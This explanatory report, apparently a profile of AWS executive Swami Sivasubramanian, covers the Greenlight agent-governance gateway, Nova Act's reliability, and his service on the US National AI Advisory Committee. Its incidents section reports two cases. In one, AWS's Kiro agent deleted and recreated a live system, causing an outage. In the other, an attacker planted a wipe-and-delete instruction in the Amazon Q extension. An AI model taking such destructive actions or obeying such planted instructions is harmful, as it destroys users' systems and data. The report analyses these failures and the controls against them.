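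The most serious gap in the airline example is that the rule can't find a seat for a traveller whose flight the airline has cancelled. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A gateway that blocks actions can enforce only safety properties. It can't guarantee that "no passenger is left stranded", because a traveller whose agent stops working is stranded even though the agent has broken no rule. The airline still needs a capable agent, a free seat and someone to take over when the agent gets stuck.

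Even with these limits, the proof rules out a whole class of errors, including ones that nobody thought to test for, even when an attacker has taken control of the model. But Garman's statement that there is no way "an agent can break a specified rule" is true only if the rule is precise, the tools work as described and every relevant action goes through the gateway. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that companies will have to test each rule only once. That also seems too strong, since a new or changed tool can invalidate the assumptions behind an old proof.

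### How good is the evidence?

No outside test of Greenlight appears to have been published by early December 2026, when the service was days old. The customers that AWS names are mostly at the planning stage. Delta Air Lines intends to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reason for each decision, according to Pogorelec. Support for several agents working together is still to come, although many companies already build agents that way.

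Customers may also find Greenlight harder to use than the advertising implies. A developer can start by typing "govern my agent", but Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice. Dickson advises companies to start by only logging what a new rule would have blocked, give each rule a named owner, and keep a person in charge of anything irreversible until people trust the rules. This seems sensible, and it means Greenlight won't remove human review soon.

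Another AWS agent product, Nova Act, operates websites through a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. AWS advertised 90% reliability on tasks that early customers had built when it opened Nova Act to all customers in December 2025. In March 2025, Amazon had reported scores above 90% on its own narrower tests of skills such as choosing a date or using a drop-down menu. Both figures come from Amazon, and neither measures safety, because they don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones.

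Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it is low for unsupervised work. An agent with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time, and at the airline's scale it would fail 10,000 times a day. Nova Act came from Amazon's AGI organisation, so neither the product nor the figure came from Sivasubramanian's group.

### What happened with AWS's own agents

Two incidents involving AWS's coding agents show how these controls can fail. The first was an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate it. This interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, for 13 hours.

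Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". The company said an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon denied that any such event had affected AWS.

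Amazon blames the excessive permissions on the people using Kiro. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't clear the product as fully as the company suggests. AWS itself tells customers to limit an agent's actions with external controls rather than rely on its judgement. This advice is meant to stop an agent with too much access from deleting a live system, and AWS's own engineers hadn't followed it. AWS also says on its security blog that the safety mechanisms in coding agents "remain imperfect", and it recommends human approval before changes go live. Kiro was in Sivasubramanian's organisation at the time.

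The other incident came earlier, in July 2025. 404 Media reported that an attacker had added an instruction to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The instruction was for the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. AWS published the altered version to users. The extension had been installed more than 900,000 times in all, though far fewer people would have received that version.

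AWS said the attacker had exploited an access token with excessive permissions, and that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. It withdrew the version, released a clean one and said no customer resources had been affected. Sivasubramanian was very probably responsible for the extension, since AWS had formed his agent group four months earlier.

Greenlight might have stopped Kiro if Kiro's commands had passed through a gateway with a rule against deleting live systems. It would have helped less with Amazon Q, because a coding agent on a developer's own machine can often run commands directly, with the developer's permissions, without going through a gateway. A sandbox around the agent would have limited the damage, but the developer would have had to set one up beforehand.

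## What did he do on the US advisory committee, and what has he said about AI policy?

Sivasubramanian was one of the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a presidential advisory committee. According to AWS, he served from May 2022 to May 2025. The committee had published more than 30 papers by January 2025. These are collective documents, so they are much better evidence of what the committee wanted than of what he did.

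### What the committee was for

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the first members on 14 April 2022, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that handled the committee's administration. Members served for three years, and the department said the commerce secretary could give them a second term. The first meeting, on 4 May 2022, was open to the public by webcast.

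The Act gave the committee a long list of subjects to advise on, including US competitiveness, the workforce, legal accountability and progress toward artificial general intelligence. The committee could send recommendations to the president and Congress, but it couldn't make rules or give orders to agencies.

Twelve of the 27 members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic, and a thirteenth ran a software trade association. Seven were academics. The other seven came from non-profit groups and the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions. One of them, Zoë Baird, left in October 2022 for a job at the Commerce Department, so industry held half of the 26 remaining seats when the committee wrote its first report.

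### His place on it

Each committee member joined two of the five working groups. NAIAC's first-year report (2023) lists Sivasubramanian in the groups on research and development and on international cooperation, neither of which he chaired. He wasn't in the group on trustworthy AI, which dealt with how to assess and govern AI systems and so came closest to safety policy.

His own views are hard to identify in the committee's papers. The first-year report includes personal statements by ten of the 26 members, among them executives from Anthropic, IBM, Salesforce and Workday, but none by him. Readers can infer little from this, since most members didn't contribute one.

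Minutes and member lists add little. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) list him for a virtual meeting on 22 February 2024, but his name and seven others are marked with an asterisk, so he may not have attended. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Listening Session Minutes* (2024) list six members for a public session that July, and he and most of his colleagues aren't among them. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024) names him only as a member. He may have said more in the committee's public meetings, which were recorded, than these documents show.

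### What the committee advised in its first year

The first-year report is dated May 2023, and the committee announced it on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). The report sets out 14 objectives and 24 actions, which the working groups developed and the full committee presented as its consensus.

The research proposals fall within the scope of Sivasubramanian's first group. The best known concerns the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give students, universities, small businesses and others the computing power and data that usually only large companies can afford. A separate task force had already drawn up a roadmap, and NAIAC urged the White House to carry it out. NAIAC also warned against "the further centralization of power within industry" and said a resource with only a few suppliers would fail.

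NAIAC also wanted an observatory to track progress in AI and report at least every three years. It wanted more money for research into how AI systems affect the people and institutions around them, which would include work on risks to civil rights and on existential risks, which it mentioned briefly.

The committee backed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide released in January 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. It proposed that the president order at least three agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. For companies, the committee suggested training and encouragement, but said the government could also go further by making federal funding conditional on using the framework, or by checking that its contractors had adopted it or something similar.

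The committee also found that the government wasn't following its own instructions on AI. Thirty-six of the 40 major agencies that should have published plans for regulating AI hadn't done so, and the post of director of the National AI Initiative Office had been empty since August 2022. NAIAC therefore asked for a senior official in charge of AI at every agency, a chief responsible AI officer for the whole government, and at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department to enforce civil rights law where AI was involved.

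On the workforce, the committee adopted an earlier commission's proposal for a national academy for digital skills. The first class would have about 500 students, who would work in government for five years in return for their education. The committee also recommended better data on the job market and lower immigration barriers for technical workers, noting that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad.

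Sivasubramanian's second group covered international cooperation. Here, the committee proposed translating the NIST framework and promoting it to other governments, creating an international coalition on AI for climate work, and setting up a research institute with partner countries.

### A disagreement about rights

Four members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, welcomed many of the report's recommendations but thought it didn't go far enough. Their joint statement, which Haven's research institute, Data & Society, republished as *Member Perspective*, called for a strategy that "prioritizes civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They had wanted the committee to build its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House published in October 2022, but the report only refers to it.

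They also argued that Congress needed to pass laws, starting with basic data privacy, because AI companies had gathered so much money, data, computing power and talent. They wanted the committee to air its disagreements in public.

All four had worked alongside Sivasubramanian, Haven and O'Sullivan in his research group and Ballantyne and Pasquale in the one on international cooperation. The report doesn't attribute arguments to individuals, so it doesn't show how he answered them. O'Sullivan ran an AI company herself, so the split wasn't simply between companies and everyone else.

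The four seem to have had some effect. In October 2023 the committee adopted a recommendation on using the NIST framework in a way that respects rights, according to NIST's *NAIAC* (2025).

### What the government did with the advice

As examples of its impact, NAIAC (2024) cites the appointment of chief AI officers, the White House AI Council, agencies' adoption of the NIST framework and the national research resource. All of these match the committee's advice, but they may not have resulted from it. For instance, another body produced the roadmap for the research resource, and the NIST framework already had many supporters.

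The committee's best claim to have influenced policy concerns chief AI officers. It asked for an executive order requiring agencies to put a senior official in charge of AI. Five months after the date on its report, President Biden signed an order that began that process, though officials may already have been planning it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

NAIAC worked faster in its second year, meeting in public nearly every month. It recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents involving AI, advised on how to set up NIST's new AI Safety Institute, and asked agencies to publish their policies for using high-risk AI. It also wanted to narrow an exception that let agencies leave common commercial products off their public lists of AI uses. In October 2023 it issued a statement on existential risk. In May 2024 it issued a paper on AI safety, *Findings & Recommendations*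 (2024), which lists Sivasubramanian as a member.

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee voted to approve a draft report to his administration. FedScoop reported that the draft set out ten priorities and that the committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, praised Trump's commitment to AI. NAIAC (2025) wrote that it developed its recommendations to fit "the administration's stated AI priorities".

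The report's emphasis clearly differs from that of 2023. Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) lists its five overarching themes as competitiveness and innovation, government capacity and AI literacy, national priorities, partnerships with business, and American leadership in AI governance. Civil rights, which had its own objective in 2023, isn't one of the five, although individual recommendations could still touch on it. An advisory committee has to persuade whoever is in office, so some adjustment was to be expected. Sivasubramanian was still a member according to AWS's dates, but it is unclear whether he voted.

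His service ended with his three-year term. The committee exists by law, so it didn't end when the first members' terms did, but the commerce secretary then had to reappoint or replace them. It is unclear whether that happened. NIST's archive of the committee's papers stops in January 2025.

### What he has said himself

Sivasubramanian made his clearest statement on AI policy when he was appointed in 2022, in a few sentences published in Amazon Science's *Swami Sivasubramanian named to National AI Advisory Committee*. He said he was excited to help the country lead in responsible AI, offer inclusive jobs and education, and protect "civil rights and liberties in our digital age". He also called AI "the most transformational technology of our generation".

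His sentence about jobs and rights repeats the government's wording almost exactly. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Alondra Nelson, who then led the White House science office, had listed the same aims in the same order. His version changes "ethical" to "responsible" and shortens "civil rights and civil liberties". The sentence shows that he was willing to endorse the government's goals in public, but it is weak evidence of how much weight he gives them.

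The enthusiasm sounds more like his own, or at least Amazon's. He ended with the company slogan "It's still Day One!", and the statement appeared on Amazon's research site under his job title, so he was speaking as an Amazon executive as well as a new public adviser.

The statement hints at two risks, that AI could damage people's rights and that some people could miss out on its benefits. It doesn't mention biased decisions, deliberate misuse or loss of control over AI systems, and takes no position on regulation. These omissions mean little, because the statement was a short note celebrating an appointment, written months before the release of ChatGPT.

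He later praised Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS product, as a milestone in AI safety. This suggests that he thinks technical safeguards matter, but it doesn't show whether he thinks the law should require them.

The committee's papers don't establish his own views either. The first-year report says it doesn't necessarily represent the complete opinion of each member or their employer. It would be wrong to credit Sivasubramanian with the call for incident reporting, for example, or blame him for the weaker emphasis on rights in 2025.

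### Should company executives have been on the committee?

The obvious objection is that executives were advising on rules for their own products. AWS sells computing and AI to businesses and the federal government, so advice on standards, research computing or government purchasing could affect its income. Even an executive acting in good faith may believe, after years of building a product, that the rules that suit it are the best ones.

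Several of the first-year recommendations could have affected AWS, and not all in the same direction.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on AWS |
| --- | --- |
| Spread the national research resource across many suppliers | Less chance of becoming the dominant supplier |
| Check that federal contractors use the NIST framework or a similar one | Extra work, though easier for a large company than for a small rival |
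| Promote the NIST framework abroad | Easier compliance with foreign rules |
| Lower immigration barriers for technical workers | More people to hire |
| Fund more civil rights enforcement involving AI | More legal scrutiny of customers' AI systems |

The committee's recommendations clearly went beyond what large technology companies would want. The warning about concentrated power is especially striking because the subject fell within the remit of a group that included executives from AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic. But the table can't show what the committee left out. Because the committee worked by consensus, a proposal that companies strongly opposed, such as binding limits on their products, might never have reached the final text. The four members who wanted new laws had to argue for them in a separate statement.

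Members also had to follow federal ethics rules. They were unpaid, disclosed their finances and certified that they weren't registered lobbyists. They couldn't discuss or vote on matters that affected their own or their employer's financial interests unless an exception or waiver applied. In May 2024 the committee scheduled a presentation on conflicts of interest before it debated that day's proposals, according to its agenda (NAIAC, 2024).

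These rules work best for narrow decisions, such as whether to give AWS a contract. They are harder to apply to general advice, because almost any AI policy affects a company that sells AI to so many customers. If Sivasubramanian had stepped aside whenever a policy affected his company, he could hardly have taken part, so his participation depended heavily on exceptions to the rules. The list of working groups doesn't show who stepped aside from which discussion.

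There is still a good case for including people like him. A committee that plans a national research resource needs to know what large computing systems cost, how they fail and how to share them among thousands of users. Few people outside the big cloud companies have run anything of that size. The academics, union officials and civil society groups on the committee could challenge what the executives told them. Outsiders could too, and NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists submissions from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Policy, among others.

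On balance, it seems reasonable for executives to have sat on a committee that could only advise, provided they didn't dominate it, though half of the seats is close to the limit. The committee could have answered much of the objection by publishing who argued for each recommendation, who opposed it and who recused themselves. This would also have shown what Sivasubramanian contributed.
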